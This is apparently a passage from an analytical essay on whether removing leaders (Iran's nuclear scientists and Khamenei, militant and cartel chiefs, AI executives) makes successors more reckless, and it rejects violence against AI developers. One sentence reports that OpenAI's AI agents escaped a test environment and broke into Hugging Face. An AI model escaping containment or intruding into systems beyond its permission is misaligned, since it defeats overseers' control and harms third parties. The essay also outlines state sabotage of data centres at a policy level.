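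Khamenei's ruling therefore probably expressed a policy he had also chosen for practical reasons. That policy still held in March 2025, when American intelligence agencies judged that he had not reauthorized the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Under him Iran came very close to having the material for a bomb, but he seems not to have ordered one.

Other Iranians had begun to question the ban in public. In 2021 the intelligence minister, Mahmoud Alavi, compared Iran to a cornered cat that might behave differently from a free one. Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said in 2024 that Iran would change its military doctrine if its existence were threatened. These were conditional warnings aimed at foreign audiences, so they are weak evidence of a plan. In September 2025 about 70 members of parliament went further, signing a letter in which they asked for a review of the doctrine and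 argued that building and keeping a bomb as a deterrent differed from using one.

### The killings of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, starting a 12-day war. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* describes a separate operation that night against ten senior nuclear scientists. Earlier killings had mostly happened on the way to work, and the scientists apparently thought they were safe at home. Israel hit nine of them at home at the same time so that none could warn the others, and killed the tenth within hours. Israel's ambassador to France put the total at 14 or more, according to Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security identified 19 dead, but found no link to weapons work for eight of them, and one may have died only because a neighbouring building exploded.

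It had much better information about the 11 Israel named. Their average age was 60, and nine had worked on the Amad Plan. Six were experts in explosives or in setting them off at many points at once, and four were experts in neutron initiators, the devices that start the chain reaction. One of the 11, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, had survived an assassination attempt in 2010 and later headed Iran's atomic energy organization. Shortly before his death he said on television that Iran could make nuclear weapons and that he would work on them if asked.

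The same attack killed Mohammad Bagheri, the armed forces' chief of staff, and Hossein Salami, the head of the Revolutionary Guards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Israeli Strikes Take Out Iran Supreme Leader’s Top Generals* (2025). Iran International's *IRGC leadership gaps persist weeks after war with Israel* (2025) reported that more than 20 commanders had died and that key posts were still empty in August.

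The National (2025) suggested that some of the dead had urged caution behind the scenes and that more aggressive men might rise. No such shift was immediately apparent. Salami's successor, Mohammad Pakpour, was another long-serving Guards officer, and Iran accepted a ceasefire on 24 June. The prediction had little time to come true, because Pakpour held the post for only eight months.

### The war of 2026 and the new supreme leader

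The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei, who was 86. *Trump calls death of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei the 'single greatest chance'* (Gambrell, Toropin and colleagues, 2026) reported his death that day, and Iranian state television confirmed it (DW, *Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei is dead, state media confirms*, 2026).

Northeast Herald reported that, according to three sources who spoke to Reuters, the attacks also killed Pakpour and the defence minister, Amir Nasirzadeh. Israel's military claimed to have killed at least five more senior figures, including Khamenei's adviser Ali Shamkhani. The Express Tribune had already listed Shamkhani among the dead of June 2025, so early wartime casualty lists may contain errors. WHMI, a Michigan radio station, lists Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of the military research organization that Fakhrizadeh once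 led, among the nuclear scientists killed in 2025 and 2026.

Under Iran's constitution, the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chooses the supreme leader. It had done so only once before. A three-man council governed in the meantime. On 3 March the Assembly met twice online, after Israel bombed the building in Qom where it was due to gather. According to Mint's *Mojtaba named Iran’s new Supreme Leader after wartime killing of Ali Khamenei*, which relays The New York Times, the Revolutionary Guards pressed hard for Khamenei's son Mojtaba. The clerics also considered two men with more moderate reputations, Alireza Arafi and Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder.

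The Assembly announced Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader early on 9 March. It said he had won "by a decisive vote", according to Business Today's *Iran leadership change*, but this is the Assembly's own account of a meeting held under bombardment. He was 56, had never held a government post and ranked below an ayatollah. Otago Daily Times' *Who is Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's new supreme leader?* describes him as his father's gatekeeper, close to the Guards and opposed to reformers who wanted to engage with the West. The strikes had killed his father, his mother, his wife and a son.

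A member of the Assembly said it had followed the elder Khamenei's advice to pick someone "hated by the enemy", and noted that Donald Trump had mentioned the winner by name. Trump had called Mojtaba unacceptable. This is weak evidence that an attacker can improve a hardliner's chances, because Mojtaba was already the favourite when Trump objected. Influential factions had seen him as a possible successor for years, and his father was old, so he might well have won a peacetime contest too, though the war gave the Guards a stronger argument and left his rivals less time.

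He may also be a figurehead in Bacon and Grimm's sense. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported in July that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures had been making the decisions. Perry's *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (2026) cites Israeli officials who say he was badly wounded in the strike that killed his father, and former intelligence officials who think the Guards may now dominate. The Israelis have a motive to make him look weak, but he has certainly been absent from public view.

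### Lost knowledge and a stronger motive

The best argument that the killings delayed Iran's programme rests on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and cannot fully write down. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons depend on it so heavily that the world could in effect forget how to make them if designers stopped passing it on. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that probably only a few people knew how all the parts of a programme as secretive as Iran's were meant to fit together. Israel also destroyed a copy of the weapons archive, which would leave recruits with less to learn from, and threatened other scientists through social media, which would frighten them.

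Iran had prepared for such losses. The 2003 minutes show its managers insisting on written records, and the surviving scientists and their students are spread across many universities. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, told the Associated Press that the replacements were less qualified but would "get the job done eventually". The physicist Pavel Podvig thought access to enriched uranium mattered more than the people. When the war of June 2025 began, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for several bombs if enriched further. American bombing then probably buried much of it. No one can say how much of any delay comes from the scientists' deaths and how much from the damage to the plants.

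It is also unclear what the killings delayed. American intelligence did not think Iran was building a bomb in 2025, so the losses would matter mainly if Iran decided to start. Al Majalla estimates a setback of years and doubts that Israel can make it permanent without constant war.

Al Majalla notes that the attacks have also given Iran a stronger reason to want a deterrent. Much of that reason comes from the bombing and would exist even if Khamenei had survived. But his death removed the man who had issued the ban on nuclear weapons and could most credibly defend it. As supreme leader, Mojtaba can keep or drop the ban, but he is a lower-ranking cleric, so either decision would carry less religious weight. If the Guards are in charge, their view may matter more than his.

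There is some evidence against a sharp turn. The leadership that replaced Khamenei's reached an understanding with Washington in June to end the war, and Trump has called its members "very rational" and "not radicalized". But Trump wanted to present the war as a success, and before Mojtaba's selection he had said that the worst outcome would be a successor "as bad as the previous person". A government that needs a ceasefire can also agree to one without giving up the idea of a bomb. Khamenei's restraint is also easy to overstate, since every enrichment step in the table above happened while he had the final say.

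## What the cases share, and what larger samples show

The table lists 15 cases in which an armed group or cartel lost a leader, along with the killing of Iran's supreme leader. Five of the 15 groups later split, and in five the violence clearly became more indiscriminate. In each of those cases, something other than the removal could explain much of the change. Many of these cases are famous because of what happened next, so the proportions are a poor guide to removals in general.

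| Group and leader lost | How it found a successor | Did it split? | More indiscriminate violence? | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq: Zarqawi, 2006 | Council | No | No clear change | Sectarian war had already begun |
| Islamic State of Iraq: al-Masri and Abu Omar, 2010 | Surviving council members | Yes, in 2013 | Yes, but only from 2013 | Syrian war and Iraqi politics |
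| GIA: Gousmi, 1994 | Coup against the council's choice | Yes | Yes | Rivalry with other Islamists, army infiltration |
| Boko Haram: Yusuf, 2009 | Deputy took over | Yes, from 2011 | Yes | Mass killing of members, help from al-Qaeda's branch |
| Boko Haram (JAS): Shekau, 2021 | Commander killed the chosen heir | No, but thousands surrendered | No clear change | ISWAP's offensive |
| Pakistani Taliban: Hakimullah, 2013 | Council chose an outsider | Yes, in 2014 | One notorious massacre, then far fewer attacks | Army offensive, rise of the Islamic State |
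| Popular Front: Mustafa, 2001 | Central committee | No | Yes, suicide bombings in 2002 | Other factions were already using them |
| Al-Aqsa Brigades: Karmi, 2002 | No overall command | Already fragmented | Yes | Competition with Hamas |
| Hamas: Yassin and Rantisi, 2004 | Secret appointment | No | No, suicide attacks fell | Arrests, the barrier and a truce |
| Sinaloa cartel: Zambada, 2024 | No agreed successor | Yes | Killings rose, victims unclear | Betrayal from inside the cartel |
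| Jalisco cartel: Oseguera, 2026 | Unclear, perhaps his stepson | Not visibly | No | Divided rivals, falling violence nationally |
| Hezbollah: Musawi, 1992 | Council | No | One mass bombing abroad | Iran's quarrel with Argentina |
| Hezbollah: Nasrallah, 2024 | Council | No | No clear change | Heavy losses, Iranian control |
| Afghan Taliban: Mansour, 2016 | Council | No | No clear change | Dissidents had already left |
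| Al-Shabaab: Godane, 2014 | Council | Small defections only | No clear change | Godane had already purged his critics |
| Iran: Khamenei, 2026 | Assembly of clerics | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Why some groups split

How a group chose its new leader does not explain whether it split. Councils chose the leader in the Islamic State of Iraq and the Pakistani Taliban, which split, and in Hezbollah and the Afghan Taliban, which did not. It seems to have mattered more whether unhappy commanders had their own fighters and income, and somewhere to take them. The factions in Sinaloa and the commanders who left the Pakistani Taliban had their own fighters. So did al-Shabaab's commanders, but its security service stopped most of them from leaving. Jalisco does not fit this pattern well, because its regional bosses have their own fighters and money but have not visibly fought each other.

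Some splits came so long after the removal that the link is weak. Nusra broke with the Islamic State of Iraq three years after the 2010 raid, and Boko Haram's largest split came seven years after Yusuf's death. Many groups also split at some point without losing a leader. Joo and Mukherjee (2021), in *Rebel command and control, time, and rebel group splits*, found that two-fifths of the rebel groups in a global sample for 1980 to 2014 had broken into competing factions. They argue that the odds of a split depend on the group's age and how centralized its command is. Their figure covers splits from any cause, so five splits after 15 removals do not look unusually frequent.

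Earlier quarrels and purges may matter too. Langdon, Sarapu and Wells (2004), in *Targeting the Leadership of Terrorist and Insurgent Movements*, studied 19 movements ranging from the Irish Republican Army to the Mormon Church. Six had carried out purges, and five of those split in a crisis. Of those five, the three that had tolerated some internal argument survived, while the two that had tolerated none, Romania's Iron Guard and Peru's Shining Path, collapsed. The GIA also purged its members, split and eventually disappeared, but al-Shabaab purged its critics and held together. The pattern is plausible, but there are too few groups to establish it.

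### Splinters that showed more restraint

A breakaway faction can be more or less violent than the group it leaves. The GSPC and ISWAP were less indiscriminate than the groups they left. Khan Said's wing left the Pakistani Taliban complaining that the group was too brutal, while Jamaat-ul-Ahrar left because it wanted more war.

*Restrained Insurgents* (2023) treats restraint as a way for armed groups to compete. While other jihadists in Algeria were massacring civilians, the GSPC could stand out by limiting such attacks and publicly condemning them. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen also emphasized its restraint more when a violent new competitor appeared. This suggests that a splinter's direction depends partly on what its parent is doing. A faction can offer supporters restraint if it leaves a group that massacres villagers, or more fighting if, like Jamaat-ul-Ahrar, it leaves a group that has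 held peace talks. But there are only a few examples, and the GSPC gave up its restraint after it joined al-Qaeda.

Violence after a split can also target particular people. *Either with us or against us* (2026) documents attacks on former rebels who have laid down their arms, a danger that arises when rebel groups fragment. Someone who counted only civilian deaths could mistake these killings for indiscriminate violence.

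### Does losing a leader end the group?

Researchers have compared many groups to find out how often removals work. Jenna Jordan did so in 2009 and in her 2019 book, *Leadership Decapitation*. In 2012 Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, followed terrorist groups until they stopped attacking. The same year Patrick Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?*, compared successful and failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders. Megan Thomas counted attacks and deaths in a study also called *Leadership Decapitation*. In a 2018 article, which PoliSciData's *How Killing One Militant Can Deter Others* summarizes, Yasutaka Tominaga studied how groups other than the one that lost its leader behaved.

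| Study | Sample | Period | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langdon and colleagues | 19 movements, 31 losses of a leader | After 1750 | What became of the movement | 16 changed little, 8 disbanded, 6 became less radical, 1 became more radical |
| Jordan, 2009 | 96 groups, 298 removals | 1945–2004 | Whether the group fell apart | 53% of groups that lost a leader did, against 70% of the others |
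| Johnston | 90 campaigns, 118 attempts | 1975–2003 | End of the war and government victory, in the same year | 27 and 32 percentage points likelier after a success than after a failure |
| Price | 207 groups, 204 removals | 1970–2008 | How soon the group ended | 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
| Tominaga, 2018 | Price's data on removals | 1970–2008 | Attacks by other groups | Fewer after captures, no fall after killings |
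| Jordan, 2019 | 1,276 removals | 1970–2016 | Group survival and activity | No significant effect on survival |
| Thomas | 133 groups, 42,000 attacks | 46 years | Number of attacks and deaths per attack | More attacks, fewer deaths in each |

Price estimated a group's hazard rate, which is its chance of ending in a given year if it has survived until then, and how much that rate rises after the group loses its top leader. He counted a group as finished when it had gone two years without a violent attack. The model also accounted for the group's size and ideology, its allies and rivals, and the wealth and political system of the country it was fighting.

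The effect of losing a leader shrinks as a group ages. In Price's model, the loss multiplies the hazard rate, the yearly rate at which groups end, by e^(2.17 − 0.073t), where t is the group's age in years. The rate is nearly nine times higher for a new group, about four times after ten years and about twice after twenty, by which point Price thinks the loss may make no difference. The difference in final totals is much smaller because the multipliers apply to the yearly rate. By 2008, 71 per cent of the groups that had lost a leader had ended, compared with 58 per cent of the others.

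Jordan's first study found the reverse. The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011) reports her finding that 53 per cent of groups that lost a leader collapsed, compared with 70 per cent of those that did not. Comparing these shares can mislead, because a group that dies young may not last long enough for anyone to catch its leader, which raises the death rate among groups that never lost one. Price objected that Jordan had tested only whether a group survived for two years after the loss. In his own data, only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years.

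The disagreement between Price and Jordan's later book is harder to resolve, since both looked at whether groups survived. The rank of the leaders may explain part of it. Price counted only a group's main leader or co-leaders. *Killing Terrorist Leaders Is No Silver Bullet* (Clarke, 2021) reports that Jordan counted 288 cases of targeting against al-Qaeda and its affiliates alone. Those targeted cannot all have been heads of organizations, and a group can replace a lieutenant more easily than a founder.

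Price and Jordan also disagree about religious groups. Price found them almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end after losing a leader, and suggests this is because their leaders interpret the doctrine. Jordan argues that religious ideology outlives the leader, and that popular support and bureaucracy also protect a group. Hezbollah and the Afghan Taliban fit Jordan's account, while Aum Shinrikyo fits Price's. Brinemugha, who interviewed soldiers and journalists about Boko Haram, similarly attributes its survival to shared ideology, decentralized structures and poor government where it operates.

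### What failed attempts can and cannot show

Johnston's study handles the timing of removals better than most because, like Rigterink's, it compares successful attempts with failed ones. Of the 118 attempts in his data, 46 succeeded. In an average year, a war had about a 9 per cent chance of ending. The chance was 27 percentage points higher in years when the government removed the leader than in years when it tried and failed. Failed attempts seemed to make little difference compared with similar years without an attempt.

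This comparison is fair only if the successful and failed attempts happened in otherwise similar wars. Johnston checked the countries' wealth, population, political system and armed forces, the terrain, and its distance from the capital. Only population differed noticeably. But none of these factors reflects the insurgents' strength. A group that is already collapsing may protect its leader badly, so a successful raid may be partly a result of its decline.

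Later research supports only part of Johnston's conclusion. Peace Science Digest's *Is Leadership Decapitation Effective at Sustainably Ending Civil War?* summarizes a 2020 study by Ryckman, who also found that removing leaders made wars more likely to end, especially by reducing rebel activity to a low level. But Ryckman found no evidence that removals made a government victory more or less likely.

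### Why other studies find more violence

A group can become more active after losing its leader and still end sooner. Suppose its attacks rise from ten a month to 14 for half a year, and the attacks stop four years later. Counting attacks over the first six months would show an increase, while following the group for a decade would show that it ended. Price accepts that the first months may be worse. His Belfer Center policy brief, *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, compares removing leaders to chemotherapy, which has unpleasant effects at first and benefits later. The comparison assumes that the long-term benefit is real, which Jordan disputes.

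Rigterink found 29 more attacks per group, a 43 per cent increase, in the six months after a drone killed a leader than after one missed, though most of that increase came from al-Qaeda's branches. Thomas also found more attacks after removals, but each killed fewer people. Thomas attributes the additional attacks to a loss of control, and the fewer deaths per attack to the loss of the leader's organization and resources. Neither result shows whether total deaths rose. For example, if attacks rose by 20 per cent and deaths per attack fell by 20 per cent, total deaths would fall by 4 per cent.

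In most of Johnston's models, attacks and deaths declined in the same year as the removal, so the different time periods do not explain why his results differ from these findings. His simplest models showed no significant change in either, and the declines appeared only after he accounted for the region and the type of operation. He also studied guerrilla wars against particular states, and when a war ends early in the year, there are few attacks to count. Most of the groups in Rigterink's data kept fighting.

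Researchers also disagree about what happens to violence by other groups. *Leadership Transitions and Rebel Group Violence*, a preprint on Syria, compares successful with failed assassinations and finds that killing senior leaders reduced their own group's violence, while killing middle-ranking officials did not. The overall level of violence in the war did not change, which the preprint takes as a sign that fighters moved to other groups. Tominaga, by contrast, found that after a state captured one group's leader, other groups carried out fewer attacks, especially allies of the first. Killing a leader had no such effect.

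Alliances may also help explain why the benefits take years to appear. Blair and colleagues found that alliances broke after removals. These breaks result partly from fear among the allies and disagreement over strategy. Price found that groups with allies were up to 52 per cent less likely to end. If both are right, a group that loses its leader may also lose the partners that would have kept it going.

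Assessments of Abdullah Öcalan's arrest depend heavily on the period studied. Turkey captured Öcalan, the founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), in 1999. The group then scaled back its attacks in Turkey (Defense One, 2014), and Johnston cites the capture as leading to a steep decline. But the PKK resumed its insurgency in 2004. Erdoğdu (2025), in *Leadership decapitation in civil war*, concludes that the arrest helped end the conflict in the short run but was counterproductive in the medium and long run.

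Erdoğdu explains the change in a summary for the British International Studies Association. A captured leader wants to prove that he still controls his group, so he offers the state concessions such as a ceasefire. Those concessions can alienate hardliners, who may then leave or escalate. The PKK announced in May 2025 that it would disband, after Öcalan, who had been in prison for 26 years, called on it to do so. He could not have made that call if the state had killed him.

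### How strong the evidence is for each route

Retaliation is the easiest route to see in individual cases, such as those of the Popular Front in 2001 and the Jalisco cartel in 2026. Its effect on the longer course of a conflict seems small. Langdon and colleagues expected a leader's martyrdom to radicalize his followers, but none of the 18 killings they examined did so. However, they generally ignored changes that lasted less than two months, so they would have missed a brief surge.

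Loss of control has the best support from larger samples, at least as an explanation for more attacks in the first months after a leader is removed. Thomas's results fit it, as do Rigterink's unclaimed attacks. The evidence that fighters turn on civilians is weaker. Abrahms and Mierau found such a shift, but in Rigterink's data, attacks on military targets rose at least as much. Among the individual cases, the al-Aqsa Brigades fit the loss-of-control explanation best, though Fatah had never had much control over them. The leaders of the GIA and the Pakistani Taliban ordered or defended their groups' worst massacres, so those killings were not the work of unsupervised fighters.

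Of the possible consequences of removing a leader, outbidding has the weakest support. The al-Aqsa Brigades are the most likely example, but they were competing with Hamas before Karmi died. Rivalry after a split does not reliably lead to escalation either, as the GSPC and ISWAP show. But rivalry can help a group survive. Price found that groups with rivals were 39 per cent less likely to end.

Who succeeds a leader can matter a great deal in a single case, as Zitouni's coup did in Algeria, but there is little sign that succession usually makes groups worse. Clarke borrows Cynthia Irvin's division of militants into ideologues, who reject negotiation; radicals, who prefer violence but might accept a deal; and politicos, who want a settlement. The result of a removal depends on which kind takes over. Shekau was harsher than Yusuf, but Noor Wali Mehsud was more restrained than Fazlullah, and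 Hayya has conceded more than his reputation suggested.

In Langdon and colleagues' study, the only movement that became more radical had lost a leader who opposed violence. José Rizal inspired the Propaganda Movement, which campaigned against Spanish colonial rule in the Philippines. After his arrest, some of its members founded a group to revive his spirit and, without his knowledge, drew many of his followers into an armed struggle. Langdon and colleagues suggest that arresting a spiritual leader is more likely to radicalize a movement than arresting an organizer, but Rizal's is the only such case they found.

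## Would removing AI leaders hand their projects to more reckless people?

In April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to court filings, the man police arrested had written that AI threatened humanity with extinction. Killing a person for his work is murder, whatever happens to the work afterwards. The history of militant groups also gives a practical reason to doubt that such an attack could slow AI down, because a project can outlive its leader and may pass to someone more reckless.

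The comparison with militant groups fits some AI projects better than others. At a large company, the board, investors and staff limit what any chief executive can do, so a successor would probably behave much like the predecessor. A volunteer project's decision to withhold a dangerous model depends more on its coordinator's caution. The direction of a state programme depends on officials who fear a rival state.

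### The attacks of April 2026 and the threats that followed

Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan on 10 April, the day of the attack on Sam Altman's home, after he also threatened OpenAI's offices. Nobody was hurt. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press report, says state prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, which carry from 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors added two more charges, and the US attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism. In Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026), the district attorney called it an attempt on Altman's life. The defendant's lawyer called it a "property crime, at best", according to WSLS's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), which reported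 his plea on 5 May.

In July the lawyer said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, ABC7 San Francisco reported. The court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, treatment in place of prosecution, but the defence was not seeking it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

Two days after the first attack, police arrested two more people over a separate incident at Altman's house. ABC News reported that their intentions were unclear. Police did not mention Altman or a motive in their statement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026), so this incident may have had nothing to do with AI.

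Threats were already rising before April. Liferaft, a firm that scans social media and the dark web for large companies, says online threats against AI chiefs and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May, then declined somewhat in June. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* reports this figure without totals, and Liferaft sells protection against such threats, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man walked into the lobby of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and told a guard that someone was going to kill one of its executives. There was no violence or arrest. Other threats came from a job applicant who accused Anthropic of stealing his work and from a customer who wanted a refund. These people had little in common with one another, or with a man who feared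 human extinction, so their threats are not evidence of an organized movement.

The Journal also reports that some executives have reacted by traveling with armed guards or by not speaking about AI in public. Several who used to warn that AI would destroy jobs now talk about its benefits. None of this has slowed their work on new models. Falling public enthusiasm for AI may explain the change of tone as much as fear does, but either way the public hears less about the risks from the people who know most about them.

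### Why people who fear AI reject violence

Organizations that campaign against AI immediately condemned the April attack. PauseAI, which wants to halt advanced AI development, said, "Violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for", The Decoder reported. It added that people with legitimate concerns are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful outlet. The suspect had joined PauseAI's public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, and a moderator warned him about one of them. He had no other role in the group. PauseAI had to answer publicly for someone it could not discipline, as militant leaders do when they lose control of their fighters. Those leaders can at least withhold money and weapons, but PauseAI could only ban the man from its forum.

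The fullest argument against violence came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for some twenty years that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, would probably kill everyone. He wants governments to ban it. After the attack he argued that a ban has to work everywhere, since a superintelligence built in one country could kill people in all of them. Attacking one executive, researcher or company does nothing to achieve such a ban. If a company failed, its rivals would buy the chips it would have bought. No researcher holds a vital secret, and if one missed the next discovery, another would make it a few months later. By this argument, violence would not prevent extinction, however certain someone is that it is coming.

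Yudkowsky concedes that stopping a small share of AI research would buy a little time. He thinks the delay would be less than proportional, since the pace of research does not rise in proportion to the number of researchers. He weighs that delay against the harm violence would do to the cause. Some supporters of faster AI development have taunted campaigners for not turning violent, which he takes as a sign that these supporters expect to gain from violence.

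He does favour force by states. Under the treaty he proposes, governments would gather the specialized chips into a limited number of supervised data centres and, if diplomacy failed, be willing to destroy an illegal one. He distinguishes this from private violence because people can learn what a law forbids and avoid its penalties, but nobody can predict a private avenger. Critics replied, correctly, that states can be arbitrary too, but that does not make private violence more predictable.

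The evidence is weaker for his claim that violence reduces public support for a movement. In 2021 Orazani and colleagues pooled experiments in which people read about protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the protesters' cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest had no clear effect. A movement that turned violent would therefore lose the added support that nonviolence brings without necessarily becoming hated. But people's reactions to a news story in a laboratory are weak evidence of how frightened officials would react.

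*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay posted online before the April attacks, gives 18 reasons why violence against AI developers would increase the danger, one of which is that more reckless people could take over. It argues that a crisis would promote people who are comfortable with secrecy, confrontation and rapid decisions, and sideline those inclined to deliberate. Frightened leaders might also rush to finish their projects, and companies might cancel outside audits on security grounds. Cautious young researchers might avoid a field that the public associated with terrorism. The essay also predicts that China's government, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, would stop talking to any movement linked to such violence.

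These are predictions without data, and the events of April are only a weak test of them. Companies tightened security and some executives went quiet, as predicted. But the stigma predicted in the essay had not silenced worried insiders by September, when senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic were warning openly about extinction or the pace of development. A commenter on the essay had objected that a violent faction would be separate from the mainstream, as radical environmentalists are, and would do the mainstream little harm. That looks right so far, but the suspect was a lone man whom campaigners had disowned, and he injured nobody. A killing might have produced a much stronger reaction.

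### Does "Superintelligence Strategy" propose action against people?

The best-known proposal for states to use force against each other over AI targets projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang argue that any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its effort. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

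The paper's ladder of escalation runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres or their power plants to wider hostilities. The deterrence chapter does not propose killing, capturing or otherwise removing executives or scientists. It mentions people as targets of spying, and insiders whom a foreign agency has planted or extorted to tamper with a project. It therefore contemplates coercing individuals, but in order to damage machines and software. The paper also recommends building data centres far from cities, to keep people out of the crossfire, and considers physical strikes probably unnecessary.

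The paper's model for sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant. Israel went on to kill Iranian scientists as well as attack their equipment, so a state that accepted the paper's logic might not stop at sabotage. Sabotaging a data centre leaves the project's leader in place, so no successor is needed, but it could still strengthen the people around that leader who favour secrecy.

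### How a successor compares with the person replaced

Whether removal brings in someone more reckless depends first on how cautious the old leader was. If the successor is drawn at random from a pool of candidates, replacing a leader who was more cautious than the pool's average will, on average, bring in someone more reckless. The opposite is true if the old leader was less cautious than the pool's average.

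The expected gain from removing a reckless leader in the second result depends on two assumptions that are unlikely to hold. The first is that outsiders can tell who is reckless. They judge from speeches and magazine profiles, and if half the variation in their ratings is error, leaders they rate at 30 really average 40, so the expected gain halves to 10. The second is that the successor is drawn at random. If fear after an attack shifted the choice by 15 points towards people who prefer secrecy and speed, the successor would average 35, and the gain of 10 would become a loss of 5. These numbers are invented, and a shift of less than 10 points would leave a small gain. Murder would be wrong even if the calculation showed a gain.

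Yudkowsky thinks that AI companies select founders and investors who do not see the difficulties. If he is right, chief executives are less cautious than AI researchers in general. But the next chief executive would come from the people those same investors trust, and so would have been selected in the same way. The old leader would then be fairly typical of the possible successors, and the expected change in caution would be close to zero.

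### Companies

OpenAI's board removed Altman by a lawful vote on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Two days later it made Emmett Shear interim chief executive. Shear, a technology entrepreneur, had said publicly that he wanted AI development to slow down, so the successor was more cautious than Altman, at least in his stated views.

Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive appointed after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, lasted about three days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats, leaving his critics with less power than before they tried to remove him.

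The dismissal is not a clean test of caution, because the directors did not present it as a dispute about safety and a law firm's review later attributed it to a breakdown of trust. Many employees also owned shares whose value depended on the company's survival. But like the commanders who split armed groups, the staff had somewhere else to go, and they were able to veto a successor just by threatening to leave.

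Employees may have become more worried about AI since then. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". If people like these took over, a project might well become more careful. But an open letter attracts people who are already worried, and many thousands of their colleagues did not sign. Boards also do not choose chief executives by asking the staff, and signing a letter is a much smaller personal risk than the walkout that OpenAI employees threatened in 2023.

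Some leaders share the worried employees' concerns. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collected several such statements in September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment (making an AI reliably pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving because he thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, which he said he believed was trying its best.

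The companies pressed on anyway. OpenAI had paused parts of its development after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But three days before Pachocki published his essay, it released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap in capability. Two days after the essay, it announced a mathematical proof by an even more powerful, unreleased model. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits.

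Leaders and staff seem to disagree less about the danger than about who should stop first. Whoever took over from Altman would face the same rivals and investors, so I would expect at most a small change in caution. Resignations like Coxon's may matter more than they appear to, because each one leaves the remaining staff, from whom a successor might come, slightly less worried on average.

### Volunteer projects and open weights

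Some AI projects have no company behind them. EleutherAI, a collective that began on an online forum in 2020, trained language models largely with volunteers and published them. The coordinator of such a project may have little power beyond deciding what to release. Once the group publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can run or modify the model, and nobody can recall it.

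The coordinator's caution therefore matters most before publication. Suppose she holds back a finished model because tests show it would help people make weapons, and ten other members have copies. If she leaves, the decision passes to whichever of the ten is most willing to publish, even if the other nine are more careful than she was. This is the clearest case in which losing a cautious leader could make an AI project more dangerous.

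Such restraint is fragile even while the coordinator is in charge. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and two recent graduates built and published an equivalent before OpenAI released the original. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA only to approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. A coordinator's departure might bring forward a release that was likely anyway.

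A faction that leaves an AI project also lacks the large numbers of chips needed to train a stronger model, even if its volunteers copy the weights and code. Fighters who leave a militant group can take their guns with them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that leading AI companies spend far more on computing than on researchers or data.

Even so, a split increases the number of groups that can make a bad decision. Suppose each project has a 20 per cent chance of dropping its safeguards over some period. With four independent projects, the chance that all of them keep their safeguards is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, so the chance that at least one drops them is 59 per cent.

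| Number of independent projects | At least one drops its safeguards, if each has a 20% chance | The same, if each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 4 | 59% | 19% |
| 8 | 83% | 34% |

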